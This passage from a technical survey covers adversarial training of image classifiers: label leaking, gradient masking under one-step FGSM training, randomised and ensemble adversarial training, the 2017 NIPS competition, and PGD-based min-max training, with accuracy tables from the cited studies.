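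At ε = 2, the one-step and iterative least-likely attacks had similar effects on the ordinary network, as one would expect if the linear estimate is good over short distances. On the adversarially trained network, accuracy was 73.5% under the one-step attack and 29.1% under the iterative one, so a single gradient had become a poor guide to the worst perturbation even within two brightness steps. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 2 is also allowed at ε = 16, so the network's true robust accuracy at ε = 16 was at most 29.1%, far below the 73.9% in the last column.

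Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, used the same training method on smaller datasets. Their CIFAR-10 network had 81.5% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 and 0.0% under the basic iterative attack. Accuracy fell less on MNIST. At ε = 0.3, the network had 94.5% accuracy under FGSM and 60.2% under the iterative attack, which reduced an ordinarily trained network to 0%. Success on MNIST was therefore weak evidence that the method would work on photographs.

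### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained with FGSM itself, using the true label, the network became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step least-likely, without it | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

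A competent attack would not raise accuracy, and the researchers attributed the increase to an effect they called label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the pattern of plus and minus ε it adds to an image depends on that label. Training pairs each pattern with the label that produced it, and because one gradient step is a simple, predictable transformation, the network can learn to recognise the label from the pattern. The test also computes its perturbations from the true labels, so each altered image contains a clue to its correct label.

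The least-likely attack chooses its target from the network's prediction, so the perturbation adds no information about the true label beyond what the network could already extract from the clean image. When this attack was used in both training and testing, accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy. It also stayed below clean accuracy under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

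Label leaking can go unnoticed when the attack still causes many errors. Kurakin and colleagues retested the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from 2014 on adversarial images made with and without the true label. At ε = 0.3, it classified 79 of the 10,000 test digits correctly only when the attack had used the true label. The attack caused far more errors than that, so total accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy and did not reveal the leaking.

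The control suggests that the excess accuracy comes from the true label, but Na and colleagues disagreed. On CIFAR-10, they saw the same excess even when they made the adversarial images without true labels. They measured how the gradient changes as an image moves along the FGSM direction. In their one-step-trained networks, after the image had moved 1 to 3 brightness steps, the gradient pointed slightly against the original one. Moving further in the original direction then lowers the loss, so the "attack" makes the image easier to classify without revealing any label. They concluded that label leaking is a natural result of one-step training.

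He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested more directly whether a network can infer a label from a perturbation. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label, computed an FGSM perturbation from it, and counted how often the network predicted that label. Agreement would be 10% by chance, and a working attack should lower it. Instead, it rose above 90% in a network trained on FGSM with a budget of 16/255, and reached about 40% with 8/255. The results show that a network can come to rely on the perturbation more than on the photograph. They do not prove that the ImageNet model of 2016 worked the same way, because the networks tested had already lost their resistance to multi-step attacks during training. Researchers now treat this label information as one cause of that sudden loss of resistance, as in *Mitigating Catastrophic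 Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*.

### What the two failures mean for testing

Kurakin and colleagues advised against using FGSM with true labels to measure robustness. A tester can instead use the network's most likely label, which usually matches the true one but adds no outside information. Another option is to maximise the difference between the predictions before and after the perturbation, as virtual adversarial training does.

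Removing the leak does not make a one-step test reliable. The 88.7% accuracy in the leaking experiment was obviously wrong because it exceeded clean accuracy, but the 73.9% in the main experiment looked plausible and was wrong by more than 70 points. Carlini and colleagues later recommended two checks. First, an attack should succeed more often as its budget grows. The one-step attack on the trained network fails this check, since accuracy rose from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8. Second, an iterative attack should do more damage than a one-step attack. If it does less, the tester has probably made a mistake in the iterative attack, and should plot the loss at each step and try a smaller step size.

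### Larger networks and iterative training

Kurakin and colleagues also varied the size of Inception v3 by multiplying the number of filters in each convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Larger networks were also more accurate on clean images, so the researchers compared the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, a network of intermediate size was the most robust. With adversarial training, the ratio for one-step attacks rose with size and came close to 1 at twice the normal width. The ratio for iterative attacks mostly rose too, but never came near 1.

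Adding depth had a similar effect. With two more blocks of layers, the adversarially trained network reached 78.1% on clean images and 74.4% under the one-step attack at ε = 16, both slightly higher than at the standard size. But a ratio near 1 against a one-step attack is ambiguous, because a larger network may just be better at making that attack fail. Xie and Yuille give stronger evidence that size helps, since they used multi-step attacks throughout and found that robustness was still improving at 638 layers.

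Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative examples, but this took a great deal of computation, significantly reduced clean accuracy, and did not make the network robust. They thought much larger models might be necessary, although Mądry and colleagues succeeded with multi-step training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the following year. Replacing the ReLU units with functions that fall back towards zero for large inputs helped against small perturbations. One such function raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely attack at ε = 4 from 8.0% to 25.8%, but it lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points and gave no protection at ε = 16.

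### Transfer rates and the case for indirect protection

To measure how well each attack transfers, Kurakin and colleagues used one normally trained network to make adversarial versions of 1,000 images at ε = 16, then tried them on other networks. They kept only the images that the first network had classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The transfer rate is the share of these that another network also misclassified.

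| Perturbations made on one Inception v3 | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate to a second Inception v3 | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Transfer rate to Inception v4 | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| Error of the second Inception v3 on all 1,000 images | 52% | 51% | 32% |

The two copies of Inception v3 differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Even so, the least-likely attack, which almost always fooled the copy it was computed on, rarely fooled the other. The researchers suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the exact weights of the network they are computed on. Their experiments with printed images fit this idea. After they printed adversarial images made at ε = 16 and photographed them with a phone, the network correctly classified 12.5% of the FGSM images that had originally fooled it, compared with 40.4% for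 the basic iterative attack and 72.2% for the least-likely one.

FGSM and the basic iterative attack differ much less in the last row of the table. The basic attack transfers at a lower rate but fools the first network more often, so an attacker who sends every image causes almost as many errors with it as with FGSM. The 32% for the least-likely attack includes the roughly 22% of images that the second network misclassifies without any attack.

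The ordering also does not hold on every dataset. Na and colleagues found that iterative perturbations transferred between two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks reduced accuracy to 2.7%, while FGSM perturbations reduced it to 16.2%. A network trained on one-step attacks kept 55.8% accuracy against iterative perturbations from an ordinary network, but only 28.5% against those from another network trained the same way. An attacker who can guess the defence and copy it is therefore much more likely to succeed.

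From the ImageNet results, Kurakin and colleagues inferred that adversarial training gave "indirect robustness" against transfer attacks. Their model resisted one-step perturbations, which transferred well between networks, and was defeated by iterative ones, which transferred poorly. But all the networks in the transfer experiment had ordinary training, so nobody had yet tried transferred perturbations on the defended model. One-step adversarial training seemed to protect an ImageNet model from any attacker who could not see its weights, until Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) ran that test in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and found the inference wrong.

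## How one-step training learns to mask its gradients, 2017

Tramèr and colleagues computed one-step perturbations on ordinary ImageNet networks and applied them to the adversarially trained Inception v3 of 2016. These caused more errors than one-step perturbations computed on the model itself. An attacker who could not see the weights therefore did better than one who could, as had already happened on a smaller scale with the MNIST model of 2014. The researchers concluded that the model's own gradients had become misleading and traced this to the loss that one-step training minimises.

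### Two ways to lower the one-step loss

Ideally, adversarial training would find the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training images, of the worst loss within the budget:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all δ whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε.

One-step training replaces this maximum with the loss at the FGSM point:

L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y).

The weights appear twice in this formula. They determine the loss of the altered image and, through the gradient, the direction in which each pixel moves. Training can therefore lower the one-step loss in two ways. It can find weights that give a low loss for every perturbation within the budget, or it can find weights that leave the loss high for some perturbations but curve it near the original image, so that the gradient no longer points towards them. The one-step loss can be equally low in both cases, although only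 the first network is robust. Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum. Training on the true maximum would rule it out, because that maximum is taken over every perturbation within the budget.

A network in the degenerate minimum masks its gradients. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe gradient masking as breaking the attacker's optimiser without moving the decision boundaries much. Some defences do this on purpose, for instance by replacing smooth units with hard thresholds that have no useful gradient, but adversarial training often does it unintentionally. Because the boundaries stay roughly where they were, perturbations computed on another network with usable gradients still fool the masked one.

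Each weight update treats the current perturbation as fixed, so training does not directly aim at masking. The update lowers the loss at the point FGSM chose but does not limit it elsewhere in the budget. If the new weights happen to turn the gradient towards a harmless point, the measured loss falls, and so does the pressure to change the weights again. This can happen in a deep network, which is flexible enough to bend its loss surface, but not in logistic regression, where FGSM finds the worst perturbation whatever the weights are.

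### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an image has a single pixel, which the attacker may change by any δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

0.1 + 0.1δ + δ²(1 − δ).

At δ = 0 the loss is 0.1 and its slope is +0.1, so FGSM moves the pixel to +1, where the loss is 0.2. The worst case is δ = −1, where the loss is 0.1 − 0.1 + 2 = 2.0, ten times as high.

The slope at any δ is 0.1 + 2δ − 3δ². To the left of the original image, it stays positive only as far as −0.05, and beyond that the loss rises steeply towards the worst case. An attacker who first moves the pixel by 0.5 in a random direction therefore has a good chance of getting past the misleading region. A gradient step of 0.5 leads to −1 from −0.5, where the slope is −1.65, and to +1 from +0.5, where the slope is +0.35.

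| Attack | Path | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 → +1 | 0.2 |
| Two gradient steps of 0.5 | 0 → +0.5 → +1 | 0.2 |
| Random step of 0.5, then a gradient step of 0.5 | 0 → −0.5 → −1, or 0 → +0.5 → +1 | 2.0 or 0.2, equally often |

The attack with two gradient steps uses more computation than the random one but never finds the worst case, because its first step follows the misleading slope. Many tiny gradient steps from the original image would also fail here, because they would climb to a small peak near δ = 0.71, where the loss is 0.32, and stay there. A real image has thousands of pixels, so an iterative attack has many more directions in which to get past such a bend.

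The example also shows how much the one-step loss can fall when training changes the direction of the attack rather than the loss it could reach. If the slope at the original image had been −0.1 and the rest of the formula unchanged, FGSM would have moved the pixel to −1, where the loss would have been 2.2. Changing the slope from −0.1 to +0.1 reduces the one-step loss elevenfold, from 2.2 to 0.2, but the worst-case loss only from 2.2 to 2.0.

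### Measurements on the ImageNet model

To see whether the adversarially trained Inception v3 had reached such a minimum, Tramèr and colleagues compared the one-step attack used in training, which aims at the least-likely class, with an iterative attack on 1,000 test images. They used the iterative attack's loss as an estimate of the unknown maximum. The one-step loss was on average 19% of the iterative loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. For Inception-ResNet v2, the ratio fell from 17% to 8%. The true ratios may be lower still, since the iterative attack can also miss the worst perturbation.

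The one-step and multi-step perturbations also pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was already low at 0.13 on the ordinary Inception v3, and only 0.02 on the adversarially trained one.

Adversarial training made the loss steeper at the original images, with the gradient norm averaging 0.17 on the adversarially trained network and 0.10 on the ordinary one. The small one-step loss therefore did not mean that the loss had become flat around each image, which would be a sign of real robustness if the flat area covered the whole budget. The ImageNet model's gradients were large but pointed the wrong way, whereas those of the 2013 malware detectors were nearly zero. The researchers plotted the ImageNet model's loss along the gradient-sign direction and along a perpendicular direction taken from another network.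 They found sharp curvature close to the image, and the slope there was a poor guide to the loss further out.

Adversarial training had weakened the attack itself. Perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3 gave a third network, Inception v4, an error of 39.2%, while those computed on the adversarially trained version gave it 31.1%. If the model had only learned to resist the particular perturbations it saw in training, the ones computed on it should not have been weaker against other networks. Label leaking cannot be the explanation either, because the least-likely attack does not use the true label.

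The same thing happened on MNIST, where the researchers ran FGSM with the network's predicted label. Adversarial training lowered the ratio of one-step to iterative loss in all five architectures. In two of them, the ratio fell from 17% and 25% to about zero. The architecture with the highest ratio after adversarial training, 16%, had remained close to linear, as one would expect if masking requires a curved loss.

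One of the MNIST networks had input dropout, which blanks out random pixels during training, and it largely avoided gradient masking. It misclassified 11.6% of digits under FGSM and 11.1% when a random step came before FGSM. Without input dropout, the same architecture misclassified only 4.3% under FGSM but 40.6% with the random step added. Dropout probably helps because it varies the perturbations used in training. The ImageNet models did not use input dropout because earlier work had found that it considerably lowers accuracy on ImageNet.

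### The randomised one-step attack

If the misleading curvature is confined to the area around the original image, an attacker can leave that area before computing the gradient. The randomised attack that Tramèr and colleagues propose, R+FGSM, does this in two moves:

x′ = x + α · (a random sign for each pixel), then x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)),

where α is smaller than ε and the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels of x′. The two moves add up to at most ε, so the result stays within the budget, and the attack still needs only one gradient. On ImageNet, the researchers used the version aimed at the least-likely class, with α equal to half of ε.

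With ε = 16 and α = 8, every pixel first moves 8 brightness steps up or down at random, then 8 steps in the direction given by the gradient. The pixel ends 16 steps from its original value if both moves are in the same direction, and back where it started if they are not. When the gradient is unrelated to the random step, about half the pixels are unchanged, and the attack would on average raise a perfectly linear loss half as much as FGSM does.

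The table gives error rates on 10,000 test images, except for the first row, which uses the full test set. The budget is 16/256 of the pixel range, or about 16 brightness steps.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One-step, as in training | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
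| One-step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

Against the one-step attack used in training, the adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 26.6%, only 4.6 points higher than on clean images. Adding a random step before the gradient step raised the error rate to 64.8%, close to the 69.6% that the plain one-step attack causes on the undefended network. Training did help somewhat against perturbations transferred from Inception v4, but it lowered the error rate by only 7.5 points relative to the undefended network, compared with 43 points under the white-box one-step attack.

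The random step also made the attack stronger on the ordinary networks, even though it would weaken the attack if the loss were linear. The researchers infer that the loss is generally less smooth close to the data than a little further away. Adversarial training made this roughness much worse.

An attack that takes two gradient steps should be stronger than one that takes a random step and then a gradient step, and on the ordinary networks it was. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, however, the random version caused more errors, 64.8% to 58.3%. Both attacks finish with a gradient computed away from the original image, but the first attack gets there by following the gradient at the image, which adversarial training has made misleading. A random step is uninformative but does not systematically lead the wrong way, as in the one-dimensional example. On the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet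 v2, two gradient steps still caused more errors than the random version, 41.6% to 37.5%, so its gradients were bad but still more useful than a random direction.

The random step makes perturbations transfer less well between models. The randomised attack caused an error rate of 31.4% when computed on Inception v4 and applied to the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 36.3% for the plain one-step attack. The randomised attack suits an attacker who has the model's weights, or who can estimate gradients by sending the model many slightly different images and recording its probabilities.

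The obvious remedy was to train on the stronger attack, R+FGSM, which needed no extra gradient computations. After 100 passes through the data, an MNIST network trained this way was more than 90% accurate under R+FGSM but only 18.0% accurate under PGD with 20 steps. The random step changes where the gradient is computed, but the gradient there still depends on the weights, so the network can learn to mask it at the new points too. Later work trained networks successfully with a similar randomised attack by choosing different step sizes.

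### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues instead used ensemble adversarial training, which takes its perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, so these perturbations often cause errors in the network being trained too. Changing that network's own loss surface does not weaken them, so training can reduce these errors only by making the network classify the altered images correctly.

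For each batch, the program picked one source at random, either the network in training or one of two or three ordinary networks trained beforehand. It replaced half of the 16 images in the batch with adversarial versions computed on that source by the one-step least-likely method. Since the outside networks never change, a developer could compute their gradients once for the whole training set and store them, and each batch would then take less computation on average than in standard one-step training. The researchers did not do this, and their Inception v3 models also learned more slowly, needing 280 passes through the data instead of 187.

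To test the result, they computed five kinds of attack, some with one step and some with many, on each of three networks that had played no part in training. They also computed each kind on all three networks at once, for 20 transfer attacks in total. The last column below gives the highest error that any of these caused.

| Model and training | Clean error | Error under white-box one-step attack | Highest error under a transfer attack |
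|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two outside networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three outside networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble with two outside networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

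On Inception v3, ensemble training reduced the highest transfer error from 40.8% to about 34% and lowered clean accuracy by around two points. Adding a third outside network lowered the transfer error by only 0.6 points and raised the white-box one-step error by 13.3 points, because the model was then trained on fewer of its own perturbations. The researchers concluded that variety among the sources matters less than separating the attack from the model. The last column is still optimistic, because an image classified correctly under the most damaging attack may be misclassified under one of the other 19.

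The models also masked their gradients less. The loss from a one-step attack rose from 7% of the loss from an iterative attack to 13% with two outside networks and 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%. Two gradient steps were once again a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step.

Reducing gradient masking did not make the ensemble-trained models robust to white-box attacks. Their error rates against the iterative least-likely attack and the randomised one-step attack were similar to those of the model from 2016. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with three combinations of outside networks. With perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy was between 59.6% and 63.4% under FGSM, and between 0.9% and 7.1% under PGD with 20 steps. Informative gradients do not protect a model if harmful perturbations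 still exist, and may help an attacker find them. Training on perturbations from fixed networks teaches a model to resist those perturbations, which are not the worst ones for that model.

Tramèr and colleagues also used a result from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another, to prove a generalisation bound for ensemble training. A model that withstands its training attacks will have limited error under a new transfer attack, provided that the new attack is not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training. Nobody can check this condition for attacks that do not exist yet.

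### The 2017 competition and stronger transfer attacks

Google Brain soon organised a public competition for the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference, which tested ensemble training against attacks designed by other people. Some teams submitted programs that perturb images and others submitted defended classifiers, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The final round used 5,000 secret ImageNet-like images, with perturbation budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. Attack programs could not query the defences, so they depended on transfer.

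The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 ranked first of 70 defences in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The organisers had picked easy images, on which it scored 97.9% without any attack. Tramèr and colleagues then published the model, so other teams could compute attacks directly on its weights. Kurakin and colleagues report that the same model served as a baseline in the final round and ranked 56th of 107, with an average accuracy of 77.3%. Its accuracy under the most damaging attack was 1.9%.

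The winning attack computed its perturbations on eight networks at once, three of them ensemble-trained. It was iterative, although the ImageNet results of 2016 had suggested that iterative perturbations transfer poorly. The team added momentum, so each step follows the sign of an accumulated sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient. This makes the steps steadier in direction and less dependent on the details of any one network. The attack fooled the defences on 78% of images on average, compared with 35% for FGSM.

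Most of the final defences built on the published model. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning defence, which averaged the scores of four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained. Each classifier had its own denoising network, trained to remove perturbations from the input. Its accuracy was 95.3% on average but only 11.8% under the worst attack. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the published model, and ranked only 24th on average accuracy. Worst-case accuracy is more relevant because a real attacker would choose the attack that works best.

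Later transfer attacks removed most of the remaining protection, even without access to the defended model:

- *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reduced the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1% with perturbations computed on a network that used the paper's own defence. That defence turned out to be weak itself, with 0.1% accuracy at ε = 16/255 in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), but the perturbations it produced count all the same.
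- *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports an average success rate of 90.3% against six defences, including the top three from the competition.
- *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) exploits residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, so that the gradient passes both through the block and around it. The attack shrinks the part that passes through. Combined with an earlier technique and computed on one ordinary network, it fooled three ensemble-trained models on 44% to 53% of images, where plain PGD managed 7% to 12%.

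In a 2020 revision of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest of these attacks leaves their best ImageNet model with 22% accuracy and the others in their comparison with no more than that. They maintain that ensemble training still helps against such attacks, though far less than their original results suggested. The new attacks were much stronger than the ones used in training, so the generalisation bound did not cover them.

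### Penalising masked gradients

A developer can also keep the one-step attack and add a loss term that penalizes the network when it starts to mask its gradients. To find a suitable term, Vivek and Babu tracked a CIFAR-10 network during FGSM training. After 4,000 weight updates, FGSM and PGD perturbations caused about the same loss. After roughly 8,000, the network's scores for FGSM examples and for iterative examples of the same images began to diverge. After 60,000, the FGSM loss was far below the PGD loss.

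They tried three penalties. The first is the squared distance between the network's scores for an FGSM example and an iterative example, computed for only one image in each batch. The second compares FGSM with R+FGSM examples, so it needs no iterative attack. The third applies when a smaller FGSM perturbation causes almost as much loss as a larger one, or more, because a robust network's loss should keep rising with perturbation size.

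| Training on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.0% | 98.5% | 0.01% |
| FGSM with iterative comparison | 84.7% | 56.9% | 46.8% |
| FGSM with R+FGSM comparison | 83.5% | 56.4% | 49.1% |
| FGSM with rising-loss penalty | 81.0% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| PGD | 86.3% | 54.0% | 47.9% |

With either comparison penalty, one-step training came close to the robustness of PGD training. The single iterative example in each batch was not enough by itself. On MNIST, a network trained without the penalty had 1.0% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 88.8% with it. Without the penalty, robustness improved significantly only when at least 40% of the examples were iterative. The penalties worked less well on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where they gave about 30% accuracy under PGD and 62% on clean images, compared with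 34% and 68% for PGD training.

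## Training against multi-step attacks, 2017 to 2018

One-step training can fail because it minimizes the loss only at the point FGSM chooses, and the network can influence that choice. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues instead looked for weights that keep the loss low under every allowed perturbation, and for an attack strong enough to approximate the worst one.

### The min-max problem

Their objective is

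minimise over θ the average, over all pairs (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all δ within the budget.

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation that gives the highest loss for fixed weights. In the outer minimisation, the developer chooses weights that make this worst loss small on average. Mądry and colleagues trace the history of such problems in statistics to Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onwards.

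A small enough worst loss guarantees robustness. If a network misclassifies an altered image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. An image whose worst loss is below 0.69 therefore has no adversarial example within the budget. If the average worst loss is 0.069, at most one image in ten can have an adversarial example. But the guarantee requires the true maximum loss, and an attack gives only a lower bound on it.

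Training on FGSM examples alone approximates the same min-max problem by solving the inner part in one step, as if the loss were linear in δ. Huang et al. and Shaham et al. had considered versions of the min-max problem in 2015, but they used one-step attacks because they thought the inner part was too difficult to solve.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticise the formulation for using the loss as a substitute for classification error. The perturbation with the highest loss may not change the predicted label. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 28% and each of nine others with 8%. The loss is 1.27, but the prediction is still correct. Another perturbation gives the correct class 45% and a single wrong class 55%. The prediction is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80, so an attacker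 who maximises the loss would choose the first perturbation.

### PGD training, step by step

For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. It draws a random starting perturbation δ for every image, with each component between −ε and ε.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at x + δ, and adds α times the sign of this gradient to δ.
3. It clips each component of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and each altered pixel to the valid range.
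4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken K gradient steps.
5. It computes the loss at x + δ with the correct label, and updates the weights to lower this loss while treating δ as a constant.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a total budget of 8 levels. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. They updated the weights using only the loss on altered images, whereas the 2014 method also included the loss on clean images.

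Apart from the random start, the attack is the basic iterative method of 2016. In the earlier one-pixel example, tiny steps from the original image never reached the worst case. From a random start between −1 and 1, they reach it 48% of the time, because every start to the left of about −0.05 leads there. Five independent starts would all miss it only 4% of the time. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) recommends several restarts because each run explores the loss only locally.

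During training, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack only once per image in each batch. Each image was used many times, with a new random start each time, which served the same purpose as running the attack several times from different starts.

### Why the weights can be updated at the perturbed point

Step 5 holds the worst perturbation fixed, even though it changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which this still produces the correct gradient. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over all allowed δ. If g is differentiable in θ with a continuous gradient, and only one perturbation, δ*, attains the maximum, then the gradient of φ equals the gradient of g with δ* held fixed.

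The function g(θ, δ) = 2θδ − δ², with one weight θ, shows this. Its maximum over δ is θ², reached at δ = θ. At θ = 0.5, the worst perturbation is therefore 0.5, and the slope of θ² is 1. With δ fixed at 0.5, g becomes θ − 0.25, whose slope is also 1. The slopes agree because a small shift in δ away from a maximum hardly changes g. In a deep network, an FGSM perturbation is usually not a maximum, so the theorem does not justify one-step training.

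PGD training does not meet the theorem's conditions either. ReLU and max-pooling units have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that these points take up no volume, so training should never land exactly on one. A more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima, which may not be the true maximum. They argue that a local maximum is still the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the update makes progress against an attacker restricted to that set. The loss may rise for other perturbations within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply and justifies the method by its good results in practice.

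Even training on an exact worst perturbation may not lower the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that the gradient at any such perturbation gives a direction that lowers it, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The corollary's proof shows that the worst loss rises along the gradient and concludes that it falls in the opposite direction, which need not be true when several perturbations tie for the worst.

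Suppose perturbation A causes a loss of 1 + θ₁ and perturbation B causes a loss of 1 − θ₁ + θ₂. With both weights at zero, both losses are 1. An update based on A alone might lower θ₁ by 0.1. The loss from A falls to 0.9, but the loss from B rises to 1.1, so the worst loss has increased. A smaller step would still increase it, but by less. Lowering θ₁ by 0.05 and θ₂ by 0.1 instead would reduce both losses to 0.95.

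Latorre and colleagues used this correction to develop a training method that approximates the best direction from several adversarial examples at once. On CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster than PGD training early in training. PGD training still worked better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why. The main support for step 5 is therefore experimental. When Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily on both datasets.

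### 100,000 restarts

To find out how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For both normally and adversarially trained networks, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each image and continued until the loss stopped rising.

The attack found many separate local maxima of the loss, with similar values. For each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, without extreme outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two perturbations, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

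From this, they conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find inputs with much higher loss. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand all such attacks.

As they acknowledge, the conjecture does not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss. Their 100,000 restarts would almost certainly find such a peak if one start in 10,000 led to it, but would have about a 90% chance of missing it if only one in a million did. The conjecture also does not cover attacks that don't use gradients, and robustness to PGD under one budget does not imply robustness under larger budgets or other norms. On MNIST, for example, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training budget of 0.3.

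Mądry and colleagues then invited other researchers to attack a robust MNIST network. The leaderboard in *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists these white-box results, among others:

| Attack on the MNIST network, ε = 0.3 | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 2017 | 89.62% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 2020 | 88.25% |
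| Guided Local Attack, the strongest listed | 2021 | 88.00% |

Nearly four years of new attacks lowered the 2017 result by only 1.6 points, which is good evidence that the conjecture holds for this network. But a single PGD run overestimated accuracy by at least 4.5 points. Restarts are still needed even when losses cluster, because a small difference in loss can decide whether an image crosses the decision boundary.

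Restarts mattered less on CIFAR-10. A copy of the *cifar10 challenge* leaderboard (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) with entries up to August 2018 lists accuracy of 47.04% under one run of 20-step PGD, 45.21% with ten restarts and 44.71% under the strongest attack.

### The capacity experiment

Training against a strong attack helps only if the network can learn to resist it. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around data points, which may require a much more complicated boundary than separating the points alone. Mądry and colleagues therefore trained networks of different sizes on clean, FGSM and PGD examples and tested each network on all three.

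Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks learned to classify digits when trained on clean images, but gave every digit the same label when trained on PGD examples. Larger networks had lower loss after PGD training.

On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide, at ε = 8/255:

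| Network and training examples | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
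| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

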